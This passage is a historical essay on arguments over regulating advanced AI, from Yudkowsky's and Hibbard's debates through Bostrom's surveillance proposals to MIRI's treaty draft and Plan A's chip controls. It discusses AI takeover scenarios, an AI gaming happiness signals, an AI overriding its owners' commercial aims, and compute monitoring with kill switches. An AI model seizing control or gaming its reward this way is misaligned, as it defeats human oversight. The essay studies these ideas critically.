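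The institute's own role in the plan is the plainest case in Yudkowsky's early writing of a private developer whose power he left unexamined. When the seed AI looked ready, the staff would "quietly" rent a supercomputer to run it on. The AI would then develop nanotechnology, perhaps in a laboratory in the institute's basement, and its tiny machines would multiply in secret until there were enough of them to "disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots". The Singularity would become public only then. A small private charity would have disarmed every government in the world without the consent of any of them. Yudkowsky expected the AI to be running things by that point, but the institute's programmers would have decided that it was fit to do so, and his account of this stage gives nobody outside the institute a chance to object.

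By April 2001 he had added a note in which he called much of the plan obsolete. He now thought a private research team could design the seed AI with fewer resources, so the institute might not need an industry, and it no longer intended to work as an open-source project. He kept the old strategy as a fallback and did not list the advice on evading regulation among the obsolete parts. In 1999 he had objected to bans partly because an AI project in hiding would lose public supervision, but a closed project would lose much of that supervision even without a ban.

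### Why regulation got a minus sign

"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for an advanced AI designed to have benevolent goals and keep them. Most of *Creating Friendly AI* is about how to build one. In its policy chapter, Yudkowsky gave a minus sign to two things society might do, regulation and relinquishment, and a plus sign to a third, "selective support", which meant helping along the technology one would like to see first.

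The grades depend on his view that more computing power reduces the insight needed to build an AI but does not help anyone make it Friendly, because that takes understanding. With enough computing power, he thought, any good hacker could build an AI, and with more still, it might happen by accident. Computers were doubling in power every couple of years, so each year of delay would put AI within reach of less capable people. He concluded that the safest time to build a Friendly AI was shortly after it became possible, when only the most brilliant researchers could manage it.

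This is a good argument against postponing research on Friendliness. It is weaker against someone like Leitl, who wanted to postpone the AI, since researchers could spend the extra years learning how to make it safe. The delay would then help if they learned faster than computers improved. Yudkowsky treated the intelligence needed to invent a theory of Friendliness as constant, but later researchers can usually start from what earlier ones found.

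He also had to explain why careless projects would not win the race. He predicted that Friendliness would take less than a tenth of the programming work, so a careful project would lose little time on it, and differences in funding and talent would matter more. He admitted that this would no longer hold if computing became so plentiful that people could breed AIs by trial and error. Safety would then take most of the work, and any project that skipped it would finish first. In that situation, he thought humanity might survive ten leading projects, "but not a hundred". He saw competition between developers as a danger, but he discussed it as a race between programming methods and said little about the pressure to make money.

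Yudkowsky believed that one force already favoured safety, because "the most advanced projects will have the brightest AI researchers", who were the most likely to solve the problem. If Congress or a committee took over, he thought, it would enforce whatever ideas its members found most plausible. He had heard many proposals for compulsory AI features, all of them supposed to be unbreakable, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbidding robots to harm people. He thought such restraints were useless on a machine that could rewrite itself. An AI had to want to be Friendly, and one that stopped wanting to would sooner or later get round any barrier. He expected politicians to see the features he recommended, such as the AI's ability to revise its own goals, as loopholes to close.

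He was more careful about a review board of scientists. He conceded that the board could do some good without understanding AI as well as the best researchers, or even the average ones, as long as it was more competent than one of the leading projects and could correct it. He weighed this against the damage the board would do by imposing its ideas on all the others. This is the right way to think about it, but it fits badly with his fear of a hundred competing projects, because the more projects there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them knows less than the board.

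Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could check compliance. Under one of the Foresight guidelines, a self-replicating machine should carry its blueprint encrypted so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector can test for that fairly easily, but could hardly tell whether programmers had been honest with themselves about the moral beliefs they were teaching an AI. He compared this to a law requiring "modular" code, meaning programs written in well-separated parts. Programmers who don't understand the idea will write code that only looks modular. He concluded that no law could both guarantee a Friendly AI and be something a court could check.

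Yudkowsky was probably right, but he was asking too much of a law. Building codes are worth having if they reduce the number of houses that fall down, even though they can't guarantee that any one house will stand. He had told Leitl to compare total risks, so he needed to show that a regulated race would be more dangerous than an unregulated one. He tried to show this by predicting that Congress would choose unworkable rules, but that was only a prediction. He preferred informal pressure from people who were free to judge each project for themselves, using test problems and lists of design features.

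His case against relinquishment was mostly the one he had made on the Extropians list. He added that Joy kept writing that "we" must give up the technology, as though humanity could decide things together. If it could, he thought, it would already have ended world hunger. He suggested that anyone who claimed they could stop computers from improving should first get every country to give up nuclear weapons, as a test. He allowed that a society might keep something like human cloning rare, which could be enough for its opponents, but he argued that a ban on AI would have to work every time because a single AI could change everything.

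Yudkowsky thought selective support had a practical advantage over both. A campaign for a ban achieves nothing until it has enough political power to pass one, while each new donor or programmer helps a favoured project at once. He favoured AI because success with it would make nanotechnology safer, since a Friendly AI could work on defences and refuse to work on weapons. But selective support cannot stop a bad project. Yudkowsky thought an unFriendly superhuman AI loose on the internet would mean "a total loss for humanity", so his policy required either that the good project finish first or that everyone else listen to advice.

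### Advice for companies

Part of the institute's job was therefore to give that advice. Yudkowsky thought a nonprofit could install safeguards long before they were needed, but a business had products to sell. A company's researchers might have little say over how much time went into Friendliness, he thought, and its managers might not want a cautious AI, such as a data-mining system that argued with the chief executive about layoffs.

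He set companies an easier standard. They should build in each structural safeguard one stage before it became necessary, and teach the AI the 10 per cent of moral content that produced 90 per cent of the effect. This applied only to companies that thought their AI might one day surpass people, and he did not believe that any given commercial system was likely to threaten humanity in 2001. He hoped the institute could eventually hire a "Friendship Evangelist" to help other projects, who would not work on the institute's own project and so could sign any secrecy agreement a company asked for.

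These are sensible suggestions, but they undermine Yudkowsky's argument against regulation. If managers decide how long to spend on safety, a project can employ the brightest researchers and still neglect what they know. He had noticed the problem and responded by asking companies for less, but he had no answer for a company that would not do even that much.

He thought the AI itself would protect people from its owners. He imagined one that worked for the internet advertising firm DoubleClick and refused to aim cigarette advertisements at anyone. He pictured a superintelligent Friendly AI that would not care how much money a person had and would offer everyone alive an equal share of the solar system. The programmers' moral views would count for no more than anyone else's. He believed that people abuse power because evolution made them that way, and that an AI need not have the same flaw,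 so he was willing to see one run the whole solar system, much as an operating system runs a computer. He did not want the AI's builders to rule, but all of these protections depended on their choosing to make that kind of AI.

### Hibbard's critique

Bill Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and had written a book on superintelligent machines. He agreed with Yudkowsky that such machines were coming and might be very dangerous. But Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called the neglect of politics by the Singularity Institute (SIAI) "a fundamental error". He posted the critique on 9 May to SL4 and another mailing list.

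Hibbard argued that the organisations employing AI researchers, rather than the researchers themselves, would choose the values of the most powerful AIs. They would choose values like their own, which meant profit for corporations and "political and military power" for governments. He expected many of the scientists who made the breakthroughs to want to help humanity, but wealthy organisations would read their published work, hire them or buy their ideas, and a government could seize the research and forbid publication. He expected the most dangerous AIs to be those able to form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people, and to run on $5 billion computers rather than the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks.

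He believed only the public could prevent this. People with wealth and power would see that the Singularity threatened their position and would try to control it. Ordinary people had protected themselves from such interests before, using political movements and elected governments to get rules on dangerous cars, household chemicals and pollution. He wanted a movement strong enough to force governments to regulate AI, and an agency to monitor its development and enforce the rules.

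Two of his other objections concerned the same danger. The institute's guidelines told builders to make an AI that could recognise "valid" and "good" changes to its goals, but did not define these words strictly, so a company could define them to suit itself. The full definition of Friendliness also required detailed knowledge of human minds that only a superintelligence could have, so programmers would decide what the AI should value until one existed. His last objection, a technical one, was that the institute relied too heavily on Bayesian reasoning, in which a mind revises its beliefs as evidence arrives, and too little on learning from experience and reward.

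Hibbard cited cryptography research in the 1970s to support his point about seizure, but it is a poor example. The American government placed secrecy orders on a few inventions in 1978, but it soon lifted the best-known ones, and it did not stop the publication of public-key encryption. His forecast about computers was much better, since companies now train the largest AI systems in data centres that cost billions of dollars.

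His account also differs from May's and More's. He expected governments to misuse AI but still wanted a government to regulate it, because he thought voters could control an elected government. He did not fully explain why a government that wanted AI for military power would regulate itself. His answer was the public movement, so his proposal depends on the strength of that movement.

### "There is nothing to fight over"

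Yudkowsky replied within a day or so, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Hibbard had written that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions, and Yudkowsky added that it also shows the danger of trusting "the good intentions and competence of governments". But he thought very few people wanted to destroy the world on purpose, and that the real danger was that somebody would do it by accident.

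Yudkowsky then argued that people had no reason to fight over an AI's values. People in 1900 seemed barbaric by the standards of 2003, and he expected later generations to think the same of his own. He thought it would be unfair and deadly for one person or civilisation to fix its values for the next billion years. An AI had to be able to improve morally, as people do, and he believed that anyone who knew how to build such a mind could easily find a method that represented the whole species fairly. Anyone who tried to build in a narrower aim would fail, because the AI "would not hear what they thought they had said". People who fought over its values were therefore "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Yudkowsky agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but only because they might let people who did not understand AI create one by brute force.

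He thought Hibbard's politics came from a different picture of AI, and listed six assumptions behind it, all of which he rejected:

1. AIs are powerful tools that serve their users' short-term goals.
2. An AI's power depends on its computing resources, and everyone has access to much the same kind of AI.
3. No AI improves itself rapidly, so AIs enter society bit by bit and it does not matter whose is first.
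4. It is easy to give an AI any morality one likes.
5. Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
6. Officials can understand some choice on which society and the builder disagree, and that disagreement matters more than how competent the builder is.

Hibbard did not hold all of these assumptions. He thought intelligence would eventually increase very fast, but only after years or decades of slower progress. His argument depends on a much weaker claim than the fourth assumption. Giving an AI chosen values might be extremely hard, but a company whose researchers managed it could still choose which values to give.

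The reply is weakest on developers' motives. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it fair ones. That is true, but they might not want to. He found it hard to believe that a person capable of learning this art would use it for something "so small and mean" as profit or power. But brilliant scientists have worked willingly for very bad governments, and in *Creating Friendly AI* he had recognised that employees do not always decide what their employer builds. Hibbard would soon tell the list that an AI's intelligence and its values are independent of each other, and this seems to be true of AI researchers too.

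Yudkowsky also relied on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a problem in which two people each gain by betraying the other, although both would do better if they cooperated. He claimed that anyone who deeply understood it could find a way to cooperate in almost any real situation, and that anyone able to build a Friendly AI would understand it. But two mathematicians devised the problem in 1950 at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, and the nuclear arms race still continued for decades, even though many game theorists were available to advise on it.

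Yudkowsky's reply is much stronger on accidents, because that part does not depend on anyone's virtue. If nobody yet knows how to give an AI values reliably, a charity and a tobacco company are in the same danger, and taking the AI away from the company will not help unless the new owner knows more. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not yet know how either. He called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete" and agreed that it was alarming not to have the full theory. He could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood enough to write them themselves.

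He left one kind of AI to Hibbard. If powerful organisations owned programs that had major effects on society but could not rapidly improve themselves, he might "write it off as ordinary politics". Those programs were not the kind of AI he worried about, though he did not deny that a company could gain a great deal of power from them.

### One enforceable regulation

The critique started a long argument on SL4. Ben Goertzel, who had his own AI project, thought the most important disagreement was about how quickly AI would develop. Regulators and outside reviewers might have time to help if true AI came gradually, but not if one design suddenly improved itself to a superhuman level. Goertzel expected something in between, which he did not find very reassuring.

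Hibbard answered the list's objections on 26 May. Some members thought government employees would be too stupid to understand an AI design. He pointed to the scientists of the Manhattan Project and said that designers would have to convince the regulators, as makers of other dangerous technologies do. Others expected rules to slow honest projects and let outlaws win. He replied that having to hide their computers and staff would slow the outlaws, while the government could give honest projects far more money. He found it harder to answer the objection that some countries might not regulate at all, which he called "a disturbing problem". He hoped that democracies, which were richer and increasingly cooperative, would develop AI first.

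He put the probability that unregulated AI would be unsafe close to 1, but did not show how he arrived at that figure. He also thought that regulation would do more harm than good in 2003, because no project was near a breakthrough. The two men were therefore arguing about a future law. Hibbard wanted one once machines began to show real intelligence, and Yudkowsky thought that by then it could easily be too late.

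On the same day, Yudkowsky challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one specific regulation, "in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said that none of them had yet met this challenge. Hibbard quoted it three days later and tried to meet it. He said he had no experience of politics or law enforcement, and that professionals would have to improve on his draft.

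His rule would cover any machine that could learn and could perform at least a set number of operations per second, which he guessed should be 10^15. That was 25 times the speed of the supercomputer centre he gave as an example of where AI would first appear. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only source of reward. Experts on human behaviour would train it to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Harmless programs that needed more computing power could get an exemption after an inspection.

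Hibbard described two ways to enforce the rule. In the strict version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build large learning machines, perhaps with several competing designs. In the looser version, private projects could get a licence, but inspectors would join their design teams, and the designers would have to prove they were following the rule. In both versions the government would watch computer chips, because very few factories can make them. Any chip above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the threshold would contain a device that detected when the chip was working in a large cluster and shut it down unless the owner had an inspection certificate. The police would also recruit informers, since a big project needs many people and people have disputes. Treaties would ban military use and set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

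He listed ways all this might fail. Goertzel's project might reach human intelligence with a ten-thousandth of the computing power he had assumed. Or Saddam Hussein might spend his truckloads of $100 bills on a million PlayStation 2 consoles and build an AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

The first half of the draft illustrates Yudkowsky's fear. An AI that valued only signs of happiness might find that it could produce them without making anyone happy. Yudkowsky published this objection in 2008, imagining an AI that filled the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. A law with Hibbard's wording would have required every large project in the country to build in this mistake, even if its developers recognized it.

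The threshold would also have become outdated. Hibbard thought that chips would stop improving at around 10^12 operations per second, which he considered plenty for home use. A PlayStation 5, released in 2020, performs about ten times as many. A single Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 at the low precision that AI needs, enough to reach the limit he meant for a huge machine.

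Licensing and inspection are harder to dismiss because they do not require a theory of Friendliness. An inspector who does not know how to build a safe AI can still refuse a licence to a designer who cannot show that a design is safe. Yudkowsky's main arguments against regulation were about officials who force the wrong design on people, and they are much weaker against officials who only tell people to stop. He could still say that a halt would help outlaws and rogue states, but the more computing power an AI needs, the harder it is for these groups to hide. He later supported an international treaty to limit AI development.

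### Which kind of villain?

In both documents and in his answer to Hibbard, Yudkowsky described an AI that destroys humanity because its builders made a mistake. He thought almost anyone could make that mistake, whether a company, a charity, a rogue state or a hacker. He also wrote about governments as military powers that might kill everyone with nanotechnology, but mainly as regulators who would make AI more dangerous by meddling. He hardly considered that they might misuse a working AI, because he did not think anyone able to build one would misuse it.

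Yudkowsky excused companies from that charge for the same reason, but he did not think they were kinder than governments. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he considered whether "a government or a company" that had gained ultimate power through nanotechnology would hand it over to a group of supposedly incorruptible people. His answer for both was "Not in today's world."

He examined how competent private developers were and, more briefly, how commercial pressure might limit their work on safety. But he neglected the possibility that a competent developer might have selfish aims, even after Hibbard had described it to him in detail. He wanted to persuade companies to build AI more carefully, but he also wanted to keep governments from stopping the companies that would not listen.

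Hibbard later added a note to his critique accusing the institute of "contempt for the democratic process". The institute reminded him of Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s, who claimed to serve humanity but despised ordinary people. The comparison is harsh, since Yudkowsky wanted the AI's values to represent everyone and gave its programmers no special say. But he expected the AI to work out those values by studying human minds, and did not propose asking the public whether anyone should build it.

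## Surveillance as a threat and as a safeguard

Hibbard wanted governments to watch computer chips so that nobody could build a dangerous AI in secret. A government could also use such powers to make itself impossible to remove. A year earlier, in *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) had counted a repressive world regime among the disasters that could ruin humanity's future, and had recommended better surveillance to help prevent the others, including dangerous AI.

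### When a government is the catastrophe

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe. In one of his examples, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement takes over the world, uses advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent rebellion, and stops technological progress for good. In another, technology advances, but an intolerant world government permits only a small part of the good it could do.

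Bostrom added that a small group might form such a government if they controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. The future might then reflect only "the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers". This is evidence against the inheritance claim, because a writer from the Extropians list treated an AI's private owners as a threat to humanity before Hibbard accused the Singularity Institute of overlooking them. But Bostrom gave the idea one short paragraph and did not discuss how to restrain those owners.

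He said much more about what states should do. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built an assembler and that dangerous replicators were much easier to design than a defence against them. In that case, he wanted countries to agree on limits and a thorough monitoring programme, and to use force against any country that refused. He thought pressing ahead without adequate regulation would itself be an act of aggression, and more dangerous to the world than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions.

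Bostrom also thought there was a strong case for developing surveillance "as vigorously as possible", because it would make necessary rules easier to enforce. In a footnote he conceded that dictators could use it too, and recommended Brin's remedy of mutual transparency. May had looked forward to governments being unable to enforce their rules, which Bostrom considered one of the main reasons humanity might not survive.

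### One authority at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) named a kind of world order that could either be a catastrophe or prevent one. A singleton is a world with one decision-making body at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that nearly everyone follows and enforces.

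A singleton can solve problems that independent states cannot. Two states may both prefer peace and still arm against each other because neither can trust the other to stop. A single authority above them could end the arms race. Bostrom thought a singleton created early enough could also stop any state, group or individual from using a decisive technological lead to seize enormous resources or harm everyone else.

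A bad singleton is dangerous because it rules everyone and so has no neighbours. When an ordinary country is badly governed, some of its people leave, its rivals overtake it, and their success gives reformers an example to point to. Bostrom thought surveillance might let a singleton last for ever by catching every internal challenge. He also noted that wider use of cryptography might make a centralised singleton harder to form. May would have considered this a good reason to spread cryptography, but Bostrom mentioned it only as something that might affect his forecast that a singleton would probably form eventually.

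### Caplan's odds

Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, thought that uniting the world to prevent catastrophes could cause a worse one. He argued this in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. In a preview of the chapter for Econlib (2005), Caplan wrote that the best thing one could say about the main totalitarian regimes was that they did not last very long. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao.

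These regimes softened when leaders died and their successors believed less firmly in the cause. The successors could also see that freer countries were richer. Caplan worried that technology would remove the problem of succession and that world government would leave no freer countries for comparison. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* takes up his points about technology: better surveillance would expose opponents, new methods of controlling behaviour would make people more obedient, and medicine might keep a dictator alive much longer.

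Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if the number fell to one. He thought exaggerated fears of doomsday might persuade people to accept world government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat".

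Caplan admitted that his figures involved a lot of guesswork. Whether unification is a mistake also depends on how much danger it would remove. In 2002 Bostrom had thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. If a world government could eliminate a risk that large, the benefit would roughly equal the harm from Caplan's 25 per cent chance of tyranny, or exceed it for somebody who thinks extinction is worse. But no government could eliminate all of the risk, so on these figures Caplan's argument is stronger unless tyranny is much less bad than extinction.

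### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) made a much fuller case for surveillance. It compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody knows how to uninvent a technology once it has been drawn.

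His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but physicists did not know this when they first thought of a chain reaction. Bostrom concluded that humanity had been lucky. The argument he built on this has five steps:

1. If technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions.
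2. Under present conditions, police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups in advance, states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people have very varied motives.
3. Giving up technology or changing people's motives would not be a general solution.
4. A general solution therefore requires extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.
5. Both take years to build, and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, so waiting for it could be fatal.

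The first two steps together make up the hypothesis. By "devastation" Bostrom meant something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasted over a decade. He regarded the hypothesis as an open question, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false.

Bostrom described four ways the world could be vulnerable. A technology might make mass destruction easy for individuals, as the glass-and-battery bomb would. It might reward a powerful state for striking first. It might give millions of people a reason to each do a little damage, as in a much worse version of global warming. Or it might be dangerous in a way nobody foresaw, like a physics experiment that destroys the planet. Surveillance of individuals is most useful against the first kind. Bostrom thought such surveillance could make conflict between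 states worse, because the bloodiest wars had depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

For the third step, Bostrom argued that stopping all technological development would be close to impossible and would itself be an existential catastrophe, but he favoured giving up or delaying particularly dangerous research, such as laser enrichment of uranium. He was also pessimistic about changing people's motives. If more than one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever happened to them, there would be over 8,000 such people in a world of eight billion. He called this group the "apocalyptic residual" and estimated that halving it might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

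That estimate follows from uncertainty about how destructive the technology would be. Devastation might require thousands of attackers or only one. Halving the number of attackers prevents it only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one, a gap of a factor of two, or about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of three to six orders of magnitude, the chance that halving makes the difference is between 0.3/6 and 0.3/3, or 5 to 10 per cent.

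### The freedom tag

Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very effective policing might look like. In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted sound and video, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the recording and can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other people and programs monitor the officers.

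Bostrom thought the system might soon be affordable. He wrote that monitoring everyone at $140 per person per year would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. With 7.7 billion people in 2019, that would have been nearly $1.1 trillion, which is slightly more than 1 per cent at market exchange rates and less than 1 per cent after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. Bostrom expected savings on police, courts and prisons to cover the cost.

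In 2006 Bostrom treated cryptography as a possible obstacle to central control. By 2019 he was describing how a government could get around encryption by using cameras to see whatever people typed and whatever appeared on their screens.

The names he chose for the tags and officers suggest that he did not expect readers to find the scheme attractive. He warned that it could protect a despot from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its beliefs on everyone, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would prove the ideology wrong. He also warned that even a system kept on standby would make oppression more likely. He did not judge whether the benefits outweighed these dangers. He claimed only that the hypothesis was an additional reason for surveillance, and that the strength of this reason depended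 on how probable the hypothesis was.

The idea soon reached the Extropians' successor list. BillK (2019), in *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, posted extracts from a press article that called the proposals "chilling" and misreported the annual cost of watching someone as the price of a tag. BillK's only comment was to ask whether this was another reason for the "Great Silence", the absence of any sign of alien civilisations.

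### What is wrong with the argument

Some critics accuse Bostrom of wanting universal surveillance now. In the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter replied that Bostrom thought it necessary only if a single malicious use of a biological technology could kill billions. The commenter was right that Bostrom had not recommended building the system, but described Bostrom's claim too narrowly. Bostrom wrote that a general capacity to deal with black balls that empower individuals would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and that in some cases it would have to be in place beforehand. A reader who believes this and thinks a black ball is likely will probably want the system soon.

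Replying to a draft of Bostrom's paper, Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology was moving the world towards easy mass destruction and warned against relying too heavily on governance. History gives some support to his doubt. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and a wish to kill on a huge scale, but its attempts to spread anthrax failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed about a dozen people. Bostrom could reply that the next technology may be easier to use, which is possible, but his case would then rest on an invention nobody can yet describe.

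False alarms are also a serious problem when the people being sought are very rare. Suppose there are 8,000 would-be destroyers and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand each year. Officers would then have to investigate about eight million innocent people, or a thousand for every real plotter. They could clear most of these people quickly, but they would also have to catch almost every plotter, since one successful attack might be enough. Bostrom imagined that after the loss of a few cities the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Some officers might also be dangerous, since they come from the same population, and they would know how to avoid the cameras.

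*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in *Calamity Theory*, a book about how people think about existential risk, objects that attempts to solve existential risk once and for all would in effect abolish politics, and that genocidal thinking begins with such attempts. This is too sweeping a charge against Bostrom, who thought that re-engineering human nature was a poor solution and wanted to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly condemned. But he did write that a state which refused to install the necessary surveillance, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates. He also thought it would be enough for his hypothesis if a single superpower imposed the system on everyone, so his argument gives people in other countries no way to refuse.

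A government could limit the danger by watching a few rare machines instead of everyone. Bostrom's argument allows for this, because he accepted that restricting materials and equipment can work well when a dangerous technology depends on something scarce. The most advanced AI systems currently depend on such scarce machines.

### From watching people to watching chips

In 1999 Yudkowsky thought a desktop computer and an excellent mind were enough to advance AI. Companies now train the most capable models on many thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of these chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. The Extropians' old objection that nobody could enforce a ban is much weaker when AI depends on equipment like this.

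In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for governments to shut down all the large computer clusters used to train AI. He wanted them to agree on a ceiling for the computing power anyone could use for training, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and to lower it as programmers found more efficient methods. Governments would also track all sales of graphics processors, the kind of chip used for AI. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, he thought the countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike.

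He had once planned to evade regulation with PGP, but now he was asking for the most intrusive arms control agreement in history. His opinion of officials may not have improved much. In 1999 he thought a good project could win the race if the government didn't interfere. By 2023 he expected every project to kill everyone, so he only needed officials to forbid the work.

His institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. Somewhat smaller runs would have to be monitored. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it in a facility that inspectors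 could check.

At about $40,000 each, 16 H100s cost $640,000, so the rule would not affect anyone's home computer. Running at their full speed of 10^15 operations a second each, the 16 chips would take about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations, and in practice much longer.

The draft would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to check. Inspectors could interview scientists who had worked on forbidden subjects and track their employment. This would intrude on individuals far more than counting chips does. May thought that writing on his own computer was protected speech, but under these rules an unpublished idea for training AI more efficiently could be illegal.

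MIRI had a good reason to include research. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models has halved about every eight months. If that continued for eight years, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 4,000. A model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would then take about 2.4 × 10^21, which 16 H100s could in theory perform in two days. Progress would probably slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments. But unless it slowed a great deal, governments would eventually have to control the research, watch much smaller computers or accept that the ban was failing.

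### Plan A and the charge of a surveillance state

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "Plan A", which would let AI continue to improve under a rising ceiling. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. In one, AI takes over, and in the other, a few people rule the world. Plan A is meant to prevent both. Several critics called its controls on chips an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who had helped write *AI 2027*, defended the plan in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026).

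Under the plan, as Alexander described it, factories that make AI chips, customers who buy them and data centres that house them would have to register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell the chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed to run. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the United States or China halt the work at any time, so that neither had to trust the other.

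People could keep their phones and laptops. According to the plan, someone would need to link 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model, and could hardly do this in secret. Alexander acknowledged that this might change if production of consumer hardware roughly doubled, which he expected in the mid-2030s at current rates. Governments might then tax consumer chips or require manufacturers to redesign them so they could not train AI.

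| Scheme | What officials would track | Whose privacy it touches | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's freedom tag | Everyone's speech, actions and surroundings | Everyone | Very little |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Clusters above 16 H100s, large training runs and forbidden research | Data centre owners and AI researchers | Smaller collections of chips |
| Plan A | AI chips from factory to data centre, training runs and the code that runs there | Chip makers, buyers and AI companies | Phones and laptops, at least at first |

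The table supports Alexander's main point, since Plan A would mostly collect information about large companies. He compared it to American rules on prescription drugs such as Xanax, which also require manufacturers and pharmacies to register and submit to inspections. He guessed that regulation of AI chips would rise from about the average for all industries to the top 5 per cent, and that prices might rise by a few per cent. His estimate of the change in regulation is rough, since a chip expert and an AI model gave quite different figures from his and from each other's.

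The drug comparison is less reassuring than he intended. Pharmacies enter each patient's prescription in a database that doctors across the state can consult, so regulation that starts at the factory also produces a record of who takes what. Plan A includes no such record of people who use AI. It would require consumer services to keep none of their users' data, whereas at present, as Alexander pointed out, OpenAI's staff may read worrying conversations and debate whether to call the police.

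Alexander also contrasted Xanax with cocaine, whose prohibition led to violent raids and drug cartels. Regulating chips will resemble regulating Xanax as long as dangerous AI needs large, visible data centres. If better methods let people train it on a few machines in a basement, enforcement will look more like the war on drugs.

Alexander conceded one direct loss of freedom. After 2030 the United States and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. In exchange, companies would have to publish their research, so that others with enough computing power could build similar systems. He worried that a less idealistic government would pass the ban without the publication rule, which spreads power around. This is a better objection than the one about Orwell. It applies even if nobody spies on citizens, because a government could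 adopt only the parts of Plan A that concentrate power.

The switch that halts the chips raises a similar problem. In August 2025, when American politicians were discussing much milder controls, Nvidia objected to any built-in "kill switch" and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. Nvidia had a commercial interest in objecting, but it was right that a secret way to disable a chip is also a target for hackers. Under Plan A, a quarrel between the United States and China could also cut off a hospital in Brazil from its AI service.

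Alexander answered critics who object to any new power by saying that the United States had already imposed some similar rules. In January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring makers of certain chips sold to China to check the identity of their customers and their customers' customers, and to send the chips to an outside laboratory for testing. He had not heard any of Plan A's critics complain about this. They may have been inconsistent, though someone could reasonably tolerate rules on exports to a rival and still oppose giving that rival a switch.

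### Critics from the old circles

Metzger, who was on both mailing lists in the early 1990s, now campaigns against this kind of control. In 2024 he helped found the Alliance for the Future, which lobbies against restrictive AI laws and opposed a California bill on the safety of large models. His case against a halt is close to the one the Extropians made against Joy. He thinks stopping AI everywhere would take something like a worldwide police state, because AI consists largely of mathematics and code that anyone can copy. He is right that code is easy to copy, but TSMC's chip factories can't be copied over the internet, so his argument becomes strong only if dangerous AI stops needing their chips.

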